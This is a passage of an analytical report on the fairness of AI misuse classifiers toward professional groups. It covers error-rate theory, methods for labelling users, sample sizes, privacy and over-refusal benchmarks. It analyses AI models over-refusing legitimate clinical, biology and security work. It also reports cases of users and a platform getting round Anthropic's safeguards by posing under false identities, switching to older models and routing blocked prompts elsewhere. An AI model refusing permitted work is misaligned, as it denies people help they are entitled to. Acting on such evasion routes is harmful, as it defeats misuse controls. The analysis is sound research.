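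Part of this argument applies to blocked AI requests. A classifier that reads only the text would block a toxicologist's question even if a tax lawyer sent it, so the toxicologist would gain nothing from being classed as a tax lawyer. But what people ask depends largely on their profession, and a toxicologist who compares a whole week of work with a tax lawyer's has an obvious reason to prefer the lawyer's treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) identifies conditions under which freedom from envy between groups is equivalent to equal error rates. So the premise that nobody would prefer to be in another group is less secure than the grading example suggests. It holds if the request stays the same and only the group's name changes, but it may fail if the person's work changes too.

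Long's own test of fairness is whether the decision threshold gives proper weight to each person's interests. Long and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, both derive the threshold from the costs of error. In the simplest case, where correct decisions cost nothing, the developer should block a request when its probability of being misuse exceeds

cost of a wrongful block ÷ (cost of a wrongful block + cost of missed misuse)

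If one missed misuse request does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful blocks, the developer should block requests with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misuse. At that ratio, blocks on the group blocked at 30% do about three times as much harm as they prevent, because only about one in 3,200 flagged requests is misuse. Blocks on the group blocked at 1% prevent far more harm than they cause. Members of the first group therefore have a complaint on Long's own terms, because the developer is blocking many of their requests that fall below the 1 in 1,000 threshold. If a missed request does as much harm as 10,000 wrongful blocks, the blocks are worthwhile on average in both groups. The ratio could be much higher for the worst biological misuse.

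Long holds that fairness requires calibration as well as the right thresholds, since otherwise the same score stands for different risks in different groups. A misuse classifier that reads only text may well fail this requirement. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from Broward County, where COMPAS risk scores ignored gender. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5, so a single cut-off would detain some women while releasing riskier men. If defenders who ask about malware are less likely to misuse the answers than other people who ask, a classifier with no information about who is asking will overstate defenders' risk in the same way.

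Checking this directly would be very hard. A reviewer would need to take requests that scored just above the threshold and compare how many were misuse in each group. With one case of misuse in every 3,200 flagged requests, the reviewer would have to read about 32,000 to find ten, and would often be unable to tell a convincing lie from an honest request.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden's (2021) argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* is more radical than Long's because it applies even when base rates are equal. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly sent to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 50%, regardless of the room, and nobody could make better predictions. Hedden then picks an assignment of coins in which the share of heads matches the labelled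 chances exactly.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm does worse for Room B on every measure of error, yet it seems absurd to call it unfair to the people there, because their coins are harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven proposed statistical criteria of fairness and finds that this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups.

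This is a serious objection to treating the gap between 30% and 1% as unfair in itself. Like Room B, the first group in that example has an equal base rate, more false positives and lower precision. Perhaps its requests are just harder to classify.

Hedden's algorithm, however, already uses everything there is to know about each coin, while misuse classifiers fall far short of that. Anthropic's larger classifiers generally made fewer errors on harmless chemistry questions, so some of those errors were due to the classifier rather than to ambiguity in the questions. Information about the user, which a text classifier often lacks, could separate more harmless requests from harmful ones. Some hard cases would surely remain, since even a perfect reader might not be able to tell a gene therapist's question about a viral shell from the same question asked by someone who intends harm.

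Hedden argues that unequal error rates do not amount to unfairness, but allows that they may be evidence of it. The argument is mainly about predictions and only secondarily about decisions, and Hedden accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, contends that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use and that the criteria Hedden rejects might still be necessary for some of them.

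Not everyone agrees that calibration deserves special status. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that we do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### Why the rates are hard to interpret

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a general explanation of the pattern in Hedden's example. Each group has its own distribution of risk, with some cases clearly safe, some clearly dangerous and some near the threshold. A false-positive rate averages over all the harmless cases, including those far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the developer holds everyone to the same standard. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects precision. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* likewise notes that when scores are calibrated across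 groups, gaps in such measures follow directly from the groups' distributions of risk.

A group's rate can therefore change even when nobody is treated differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences, and that judges release these low-risk defendants before trial. The false-positive rate for Black defendants would fall because the denominator would include more harmless people, although the new policy would arguably hurt Black communities. Similarly, suppose a classifier blocks 600 of biologists' 1,000 scientific requests. If the biologists also start asking the model to draft routine emails, and the classifier allows all 1,000 of those requests, their block rate falls from 60% to 30%, even though it still blocks the same 600 scientific requests.

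A worse classifier can also produce more equal rates. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested a version of this idea on the Broward County data. They grouped low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and gave them the same average scores, which discarded useful information. The false-positive rate for Black defendants fell to match the rate for white defendants, but by then the scores were barely better than chance (AUC 0.57), and the Black defendants still facing detention were no longer the riskiest ones.

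These are good reasons not to make equal false-positive rates a target. Equalized odds is less vulnerable to this trick because it also requires equal recall, and discarding information would lower recall in the group concerned. But it still allows the developer to equalize false-positive rates by blocking more harmless requests from everyone else.

Calibration can also fail to protect a group. In another example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and bases its risk scores only on postal districts. If Black and white applicants in the same district default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in districts with high default rates. It deliberately ignores information that would distinguish these applicants from risky ones. This resembles redlining, an illegal lending practice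 in the United States, and they add that an inexperienced designer could produce the same result by accident.

Blocking by topic has the same structure. Suppose one biology request in 5,000 is misuse, whoever sends it, and a classifier gives every biology request a score of 1 in 5,000. The classifier is perfectly calibrated across professions, but it treats a question about cell division the same as one about making a pathogen spread more easily. Anthropic used a coarse rule of this kind when it sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model at the launch of Fable 5, though it aimed to limit risk, not to keep biologists out. To judge whether such a rule is fair, we should ask whether the developer could have drawn a finer line with information it already had or could reasonably get. Long allows for a similar complaint, that even a calibrated procedure can expose people to a higher risk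 of error than necessary.

### What a gap gives a developer reason to check

Hellman, a law professor, gives the best defence of comparing error rates, partly because she concedes so much to the other side. She starts by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. For example, a doctor once advised rabies injections for a baby whose family had found a bat in the house. The doctor thought it very unlikely that the baby had rabies, but the disease is fatal without early treatment. Precision is a guide to how far to believe a flag, but deciding what to do about the flag also requires weighing the harm each kind of mistake would cause. Hellman argues that fairness usually concerns what we do.

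Hellman therefore proposes comparing groups by the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate, where the false-negative rate is the share of true cases missed. A society that would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person has chosen a low ratio for criminal trials, but it may accept a very high one for airport security. If a system's ratios differ greatly between two groups, it may be treating one like airline passengers and the other like criminal defendants. In the invented example with equal base rates, the classifier misses 5% of misuse in both groups, so the ratio is 30 to 5, or 6, in the first group and 1 to 5, or 0.2, in the second.

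Hellman accepts Corbett-Davies and Goel's point that a difference in these ratios does not prove that the system weighs errors differently, because the ratios also depend on the groups' distributions of risk. But a large difference is a reason to spend money on finding its cause. The data may be wrong, or the system may be compounding an earlier injustice. For instance, a parole board might count childhood abuse against a prisoner because abused prisoners reoffend more often. Even if that prediction is accurate, the board would be using a wrong done to the prisoner to justify treating them worse.

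It seems right to treat a gap in block rates as possible evidence of some other fault. Hedden and Long can accept this, since both allow that unequal rates may be such evidence. For a misuse classifier, the likely faults are scores that overstate a group's risk, rules that leave out available information, and thresholds set with too little weight on the value of the group's work. Each would be unfair, or at least wasteful, even if the rates were equal. The developer can confirm or rule out these faults only if someone has measured the rates, including those for many overlapping groups, which requires suitable methods.

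### Chosen occupations and losses to other people

Most of this literature is about race and sex. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, discusses which groups should concern us and why. Occupation differs from race and sex because people choose to become toxicologists, usually with good qualifications and other options, and toxicologists as such have no history of oppression. Hellman says that worries about biased data and compounded injustice are less likely to apply to groups that have not been disadvantaged before. The worry about compounded injustice does seem weak here, but biased data remain quite possible because developers have set thresholds on ordinary conversations that contain little professional work.

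The difference also gives developers more freedom. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the 2018 paper, divides definitions of fairness into two families, one of which limits the effects of legally protected characteristics. Occupation is not normally one. Hellman notes that for unprotected traits, developers may build separate models, set group-specific thresholds or feed the trait into the algorithm. A developer that wants to treat a vetted virologist differently therefore faces privacy and security problems, but not the legal barrier to using race.

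Vetting would also strengthen the professional's complaint. Long contrasts decisions under uncertainty with a case in which an organiser knows that 150 people are all suitable for a trip but has room for only 120. In that case, fairness does require giving everyone the same chance of a place. A developer is never quite certain about a user, but the more it knows, the less it can defend a block by citing the risk that the user is lying.

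The case for caring about occupational gaps depends less on fairness between professionals than on harm to other people. Blocking a clinician's question about an overdose may harm the patient, and blocking a network defender may harm everyone who uses the network. Under the threshold formula, the more harm a wrongful block does, the higher the probability of misuse the developer should require before blocking. If missed misuse does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary wrongful blocks, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. If wrongly blocking a defender does ten times the usual harm, the threshold for defenders rises to about 1 in 1,000. This justifies treating groups differently without assuming that their error rates should be equal.

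Philosophers disagree about whether harm to other people should count in this way. Long lists several positions without choosing between them, and asks whether we may be more willing to detain irritating people because fewer people would miss them. Hellman argues that whether a decision is unfair to someone is a separate question from how it affects other people. If an exam unfairly gives well-prepared men low grades, and less-prepared men outside the class then find jobs more easily, that benefit does not make the exam fair to the well-prepared men. By the same reasoning, harm to a patient does not show that the classifier was unfair to the doctor, but a developer weighing the harms of a block should still count it.

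For defenders, blocking too much and blocking too little can both harm safety, so it is also misleading to describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between users' convenience and public safety. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that the harms and benefits of detention often fall within the same community, since many victims of violent crime know their attackers. A hospital is in a similar position with cybersecurity. It may suffer if a model helps an attacker, or if the model refuses to help the analyst who is trying to remove malware from its server.

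But the developer sets the threshold and bears few of these losses. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision maker's interests, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. A developer that misses a serious attack faces a scandal or a government order, but if a hospital takes an extra day to remove malware because a model refused to help, the developer will probably never hear of it. A threshold that suits the developer may therefore be too low for the hospital and its patients.

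The losses may also grow faster than the block rate. Long allows that false-positive rates can matter indirectly, because each further error may do more damage in a community that already suffers many. A defender who has one request in fifty wrongly blocked will probably reword it and carry on, but one who has six in ten blocked may well give up on the model. The people who depend on that defender's network then also lose the benefit of the four requests in ten that the model would have answered.

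## Identifying professional groups and labelling their requests

To calculate a block rate for biologists, an analyst has to decide which users are biologists and which of their requests were legitimate. The text of a request often reveals neither, and an error in either decision can badly distort the rate.

### Who belongs to the group

Verified accounts give the most reliable labels because someone has checked the user's employer or credentials, but few professionals have such accounts. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access, so a virologist at a small start-up may not qualify even if one at a large institute does. Verified users also get looser safeguards, so their block rate understates the rate for unverified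 colleagues. A developer could correct for this by running its default classifier on verified users' requests, without acting on the results, and counting how many it would have blocked.

Employers' records cover more people. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked job titles to 17.4 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 1,764 organisations. Some users had no usable title, and all the titles came from a single date, so anyone who had changed jobs could appear in the wrong group. The researchers also did not know how many employees in each role never used ChatGPT. With records like these, an analyst could calculate a block rate for the chemists who still use a model but could not tell how many had given up on it.

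Another option is to ask users what they do. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) used the department and role that people entered when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, and excluded everyone who gave neither. Their eight occupation groups don't include clinicians, biologists or security staff. Stated occupation probably works well when nobody gains by lying, but users have a reason to invent a job title if it gets them better answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the user was connected to a Chinese arms manufacturer.

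A model can also infer occupation from what people write. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting people into health professionals and laypeople. The prompt treats phrases such as "my patient" and mentions of billing codes as signs of a professional, and questions about the user's own cough or child as signs of a layperson. These rules would probably miss a nurse who asks about vaccination schedules or a doctor who asks about her own symptoms. They would also count billing clerks as health professionals, which would lower the group's block rate because clerks have little reason to ask about poisons.

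In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) used a model to label the purpose of Microsoft Copilot conversations, such as schoolwork or paid work. The labels improved substantially when the model first read a summary of the same user's other conversations. Such summaries should also help a model infer occupation, since a user who asks a bare question about a toxin may have drafted a laboratory protocol the day before. But Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. In a study of blocks, that rule would remove people who quit after their first few attempts.

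Even accurate inference works poorly for a rare group. On the invented platform, biologists send 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, and the classifier blocks 90% of them. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the biologists' sessions and wrongly labels 1% of the others as biologists'. The sessions labelled as biologists' then include 900 that are correct and 990 that are wrong. If the mislabelled sessions are blocked as often as other non-biologists' sessions, the measured block rate for "biologists" is 44%, less than half the true rate of 90%.

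All these methods label accounts, which several people may share. One account in Anthropic's September report turned out to be a reseller's relay that more than a dozen unrelated customers used to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

### Topic is not profession

Many studies sort conversations by subject instead. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each mapped conversations to work tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A conversation's subject is much easier to identify from its text than the user's occupation, but people in many occupations, and people with none, ask about the same subjects.

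Patients ask a large share of medical questions. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that between 46% and 64%, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations in *How people use Copilot for Health*. In that data, according to Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026), people on phones were far more likely to ask about specific symptoms of their own or a relative's, while people on computers more often asked broad research questions. Requests also come from students. Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork was the main purpose for a majority of users in two-thirds of countries.

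Professionals, meanwhile, often ask about things outside their profession. Chin and Richmond classified more than 800,000 work-related messages and found that 61.5% were generic, such as drafting emails or scheduling meetings. Only 21.8% concerned tasks that belong to the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned another occupation's tasks. Excluding the generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's tasks. Engineering tasks, for example, made up 7.4% of messages from people outside engineering. Similarly, if a biologist asked for help with code, a topic label would count the request as programming.

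Suppose a biologist's messages follow Chin and Richmond's averages, so that about 22 in 100 are about biology, and the classifier blocks half of those and nothing else. The biologist's block rate is then 50% on biology and 11% on all work. Now suppose biologists send only a tenth of the platform's biology questions, and students and patients send the rest and have 2% of theirs blocked. The block rate for biology as a topic is then 6.8%. All three figures are correct, but someone who wants to know whether biologists can use the model for their research needs the 50% figure.

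### Which requests were legitimate

The easiest way to label requests is to apply the developer's own policy. This gives consistent labels and is the right method for measuring a false-positive rate, but it can't show whether the policy itself is too broad. The analyst also has to decide where the policy's boundary lies. In its August update on Fable 5, Anthropic calls blocks inside the safety margin false positives. An analyst who treated the margin as part of what the policy restricts would find fewer errors in the same logs.

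Specialists can recognise a routine task that looks alarming to an outsider, but their time is expensive and they may disagree. Even on the easier question of what a conversation was for, Daepp and Slaughter's two human labellers agreed only 69.8% of the time. The model's labels matched those of one labeller 73.8% of the time. Experts would probably disagree more about whether a virology request is legitimate, so an analyst should have several of them label each request and publish how often they disagree.

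A model can label far more requests than experts can, but it may be less reliable on one label than on another. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compares a model's labels with human labels using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for the purpose of a conversation but 0.55 for the user's intent. Only 35% of the conversations that the model put in one intent category belonged there. A grader from the same developer as the classifier may also make the same mistakes as the classifier. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a Google model to grade ChatGPT's answers partly for this reason.

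Their study also shows how much a label can depend on earlier conversations. They had the grader rate each answer twice, once in isolation and once with a profile built from what the user had already revealed. About one in four conversations rated safe in isolation were rated unsafe for that particular user when the grader had the profile. The study concerns harmful health advice, but a grader that judges misuse from a single request also lacks this kind of information about the user.

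The setting of a request is sometimes almost enough to label it. After Anthropic discovered that contractors' chats had run with its biological safeguards switched off, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The transcripts' origin therefore explained about 95% of the flags. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The exercise cannot show how much misuse the model failed to flag.

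Researchers can choose requests by the setting they come from. Campbell and colleagues, for example, took theirs from a contest in which students defend networks. Labels based on the setting are unusually trustworthy, but they cover only the kind of work people do there.

### Working scientists in the September 2026 misuse report

Knowing that someone is a biologist is not enough to tell whether their request is legitimate. The biology chapter of Anthropic's September report describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

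In the first, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project would identify mutations that enhance the virus, build them into infectious copies and select for the most harmful ones in live animals. Such work could help researchers develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic was suspicious partly because of that location, which an ordinary technical question would not give the classifier.

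In another case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to find genes that help a virus evade the immune system and to confirm that deleting one weakens the virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also mostly allowed requests from two other researchers who redesigned venoms and toxins, one of them to find new painkillers and antidepressants. The classifiers were designed to keep known weapons from novices, and these compounds were new.

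Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Even the user may not know what the work is for. The report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Anthropic also reports that, over a 30-day period, it examined use of its models linked to "adversarial state institutions" and counted about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential, so 35 is not a count of misuse. It also can't serve as a base rate for biologists, because Anthropic searched only for selected institutions and does not say how many requests they sent.

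Analysts also cannot use account bans in place of labels. The two toxin researchers lost their accounts for using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. That breaks the company's terms, but an analyst who counted every banned account as misuse would label their search for new painkillers as misuse.

David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist, draws a firmer conclusion in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, arguing that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The chapters on hacking and fraud in Anthropic's report amply support this. Its biology cases are weaker evidence because they show that users deliberately evaded Anthropic's controls but don't establish the purpose of the research.

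Analysts need a third label for requests that nobody can classify as legitimate or misuse. Suppose experts review 200 of a group's requests and judge 150 legitimate, 10 misuse and 40 undetermined. The classifier blocked 45 of the legitimate requests and 36 of the undetermined ones. If the 36 blocked requests were all misuse and the other 4 undetermined requests were legitimate, the block rate on legitimate work is 45 out of 154, or 29%. If the 36 were all legitimate and the other 4 were misuse, the rate is 81 out of 186, or 44%. The analyst should publish that range, since a single figure would depend on a guess about intent.

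### Requests that never reach the logs

An AI developer's logs contain only the requests people still send. In the chikungunya case, the scientists reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. The platform's developers noticed that customers disliked the blocks, so they routed sensitive requests to other companies' models. They also wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. Demand for such answers would have appeared to fall in Anthropic's logs. Another researcher, who worked on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude but used only older, weaker models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked that work.

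These users were evading Anthropic's regional controls, but a scientist who follows every rule can switch models just as easily. Suppose a group of biologists wants to send 1,000 requests and the classifier would block 600 of them. With experience, the biologists stop sending 500 of those 600. The logs then contain 100 blocks in 500 requests, so the block rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, although the model still answers the same 400 requests.

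Rephrasing can also distort the rate in the other direction. If a user asks a question three times and succeeds on the third, the logs contain two blocks in three requests, even though the user eventually got an answer. Counting by task would give no blocks, but it would leave out the wasted time and any detail the user removed to get an answer.

An analyst can reduce these problems by following the same users before and after a new classifier launches and recording what they stop asking. The analyst has to ask people who have left altogether, because even perfect logs do not contain the questions they took elsewhere.

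### How many requests a small group needs

A block rate from a small group needs an interval around it. The familiar formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, breaks down when blocks are few. For 2 blocks in 40 requests it gives a range from −1.8% to 11.8%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If p is the observed rate, n the number of requests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

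[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is more conservative. It excludes a possible true rate only if that rate would produce the observed count, or one even further from the expected count in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. The table gives both intervals for an observed rate of 5%.

| Blocked requests | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
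|---|---|---|
| 2 of 40 | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 20 of 400 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| 200 of 4,000 | 4.4% to 5.7% | 4.3% to 5.7% |

If an analyst finds no blocks, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true block rate. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no blocks in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if none of 60 clinical questions triggers a block, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The rule also applies to other rare events, such as misuse. Anthropic's staff read 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safeguard tests and found no clearly concerning misuse, but up to about 10% of all such transcripts could have contained some.

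An analyst needs about 435 requests from each of two groups to tell a true rate of 5% in one from 10% in the other, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing a single group with a benchmark already known to be 5% takes about 185 requests. Biologists send 1% of sessions on the invented platform, so a random sample would need about 43,500 sessions to include 435 of theirs. Sampling each profession separately would require far fewer sessions.

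These numbers hold only if requests are independent, and requests from the same person rarely are. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between requests from the same user. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 6.7, so each group needs about 2,900 requests from about 146 people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella faced the same difficulty. They had only 21 users aged 36 or over in Pakistan, and they treated the age and gender patterns they found as tendencies.

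### Searching many subgroups

An average for biologists may hide a smaller group whose requests are wrongly blocked much more often, such as virologists who write in Portuguese. Looking for these groups is sensible, but the number of possible groups grows very fast as attributes are added. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which can be required, excluded or ignored, an analyst can define 59,049 groups.

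When an analyst checks many groups, some will show high block rates by chance. If the analyst checks 100 separate groups of 40 requests, and the true block rate is 5% in every one, there is about a 75% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 15% or more. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 100 comparisons between a 5% and a 10% rate, this raises the sample needed from about 435 to about 1,040 requests per group. The analyst can also search for suspicious groups in one half of the data and then test only those groups in the other half.

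Checking one attribute at a time can miss gaps between groups. Suppose a classifier blocks every biologist on the API and every defender in the app, but no defenders on the API and no biologists in the app. If the four combinations are equally common, each profession and each product has a block rate of 50%, so checking either attribute alone shows no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. They treat the search for such groups as a prediction problem, in which an auditor trains a model to find a group, defined by a simple rule, where wrongful blocks are unusually common. The amount of data needed depends on how complicated the permitted rules are, so the auditor does not have to test thousands of groups one by one. They prove that the search is computationally very hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

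*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) addresses the scores instead of the blocks. Multicalibration requires scores to match the true rate of misuse, within a small tolerance, in every group that a chosen set of rules can define, including overlapping ones. The algorithm looks for a group and score level where the prediction is wrong, corrects that prediction and repeats. Each correction reduces the overall squared error, so the process must end.

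Suppose malware questions that score 1% come about equally from verified defenders, whose true rate of misuse is 0.1%, and from other users, whose rate is 2%. Multicalibration would lower the defenders' scores and raise the others'. With a blocking threshold of 0.5%, the defenders would get their answers. This would correct the overstated risk for defenders described earlier, as long as the system knows who is verified. It would not make block rates equal, and it needs reliable labels for misuse. Anthropic's biology cases suggest that reviewers could not always supply them.

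### Privacy limits on small groups

Reviewers cannot read thousands of medical or security conversations, so developers have built tools that analyse conversations without showing them to people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such tools, describes the stages of Anthropic's tool, Clio. One model extracts the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations, a model summarises each group, and another checks the summaries for anything that could identify someone.

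Clio could in principle compare blocks across professions, but existing studies have used it for other purposes. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Anthropic ran it on 249,834 consumer conversations using 17 features. Four of these concern friction between user and model, but none of the 17 records the user's profession.

Privacy rules also tend to remove small professions from the data. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations, for example fewer than 50, and Daepp and Slaughter dropped countries with fewer than 50 users. Some researchers use a data clean room to study the jobs of ChatGPT users. Harvard D3, a research institute, explains that an outside company held the data and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the results covered only groups of 100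 or more. With that minimum, a developer with 80 toxicologists among its users would get no figure for them.

Newer tools offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the published result. *Urania* (2025) provides this for summaries of conversations by publishing only keywords that several conversations share, and *SHIP* (2026) extends the guarantee to more structured results. For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise large enough to hide any one person's contribution. If each user can contribute up to 20 requests, a common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 28 requests. That changes the block rate by about 0.03 percentage points in a group of 5,000 people with 100,000 requests, but by about 2.8 points in a group of 50 people with 1,000 requests, enough to make a true rate of 5% look like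 2% or 8%. Pooling several months of data would reduce this error, but the analyst would then learn much later whether a new classifier had raised the block rate.

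## Tests with benign questions written for the purpose

Researchers can avoid most of these labelling problems by writing the requests themselves, because they then don't have to guess who sent a request or why. An over-refusal benchmark is a fixed set of such requests, which its makers believe to be harmless and usually sort by subject.

Researchers build these tests by writing or collecting harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and having experts or other models check them. They send the same questions to every model under the same settings, mark each response as an answer or a refusal, and report the share refused. Most also send harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

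Grading the responses is hard because models often give partial answers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used judge models to sort responses to protein-design prompts into five grades. Across 18 models, the refusal rate on the benign prompts was 20% counting only direct and indirect refusals, and about 38% counting partial answers as well. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, counts a response as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and provides nothing of substance. The same responses could therefore produce very different refusal rates on two benchmarks.

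XSTest, the first benchmark of this kind, had 250 handwritten prompts, many using words with both an innocent and a sinister meaning. *OR-Bench* (2024) expanded the method to 80,000 prompts by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones, and tested 32 models. The models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In the same year, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 added a false-refusal test of harmless requests that sound like cyberattacks. XSTest and OR-Bench, the two general benchmarks, are of little use to clinicians because they contain few health prompts. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 93 in OR-Bench and none in XSTest.

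### Pooled scores

A benchmark's overall score averages over its subjects, just as a developer's block rate averages over its users. The main difference is that researchers choose the mix of subjects.

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from 2,306 harmful health requests in seven older datasets. They had Kimi K2, a model with few safety restrictions, rewrite these as harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. Seven moderation models then voted on each rewritten request, and the team kept the 31,920 that at least four judged harmless. After testing 30 models, they created a smaller set, Hard-1K, from 1,000 of the prompts that at least ten models had refused. The table shows the share of Hard-1K that each of three models refused.

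| Category | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical harm | 83% | 83% | 27% |
| Drug abuse | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| Health privacy | 69% | 62% | 35% |
| Medical misinformation | 68% | 42% | 50% |
| Mental abuse | 61% | 38% | 63% |
| Self-harm | 77% | 37% | 48% |
| Unqualified medical advice | 53% | 44% | 58% |
| All | 67% | 50% | 49% |

Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same overall score, but a toxicologist would probably find Gemini far more useful, and a psychiatrist might prefer Opus. The near-tie also depends on how many prompts the benchmark has on each topic. The published rates imply that Hard-1K contains 267 prompts on mental abuse and 121 on biological or chemical harm. If those two numbers were swapped, Opus would score about 57% and Gemini about 43%.

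General capability tests can hide refusals in the same way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures. The model's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

### Health questions

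Hard-1K is useful for comparing models and subjects, but it can't show how often models refuse health questions in general. It includes only prompts that at least ten of 30 models refused, so the average refusal rate across those models had to be at least a third. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) shows how much such selection matters. On prompts chosen for being close to the point where models start refusing, Llama 2 models had sharply higher refusal rates than on the larger pool, while DeepSeek-R1's rate stayed fairly stable.

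Some of the Hard-1K prompts may not be harmless either. Human annotators checked the categories of a sample of the original harmful requests, but only models checked the rewritten ones. Fifteen models refused a request for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the magnified examination of skin. A dermatologist would probably not write this. The wording may be meaningless, but it seems to be a request for help faking evidence about a mole.

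Models refuse ordinary medical questions far less often. *HealMed* put 400 open-ended questions to four OpenAI and Google models in each of nine languages. OpenAI's o4-mini refused one of the 3,600 questions, although it had refused 60% of Hard-1K. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu. *HealMed*'s stricter definition of a refusal may explain a little of the gap, but most of it surely comes from the choice of questions. A clinician's real requests probably lie somewhere between these two sets, but neither study shows where.

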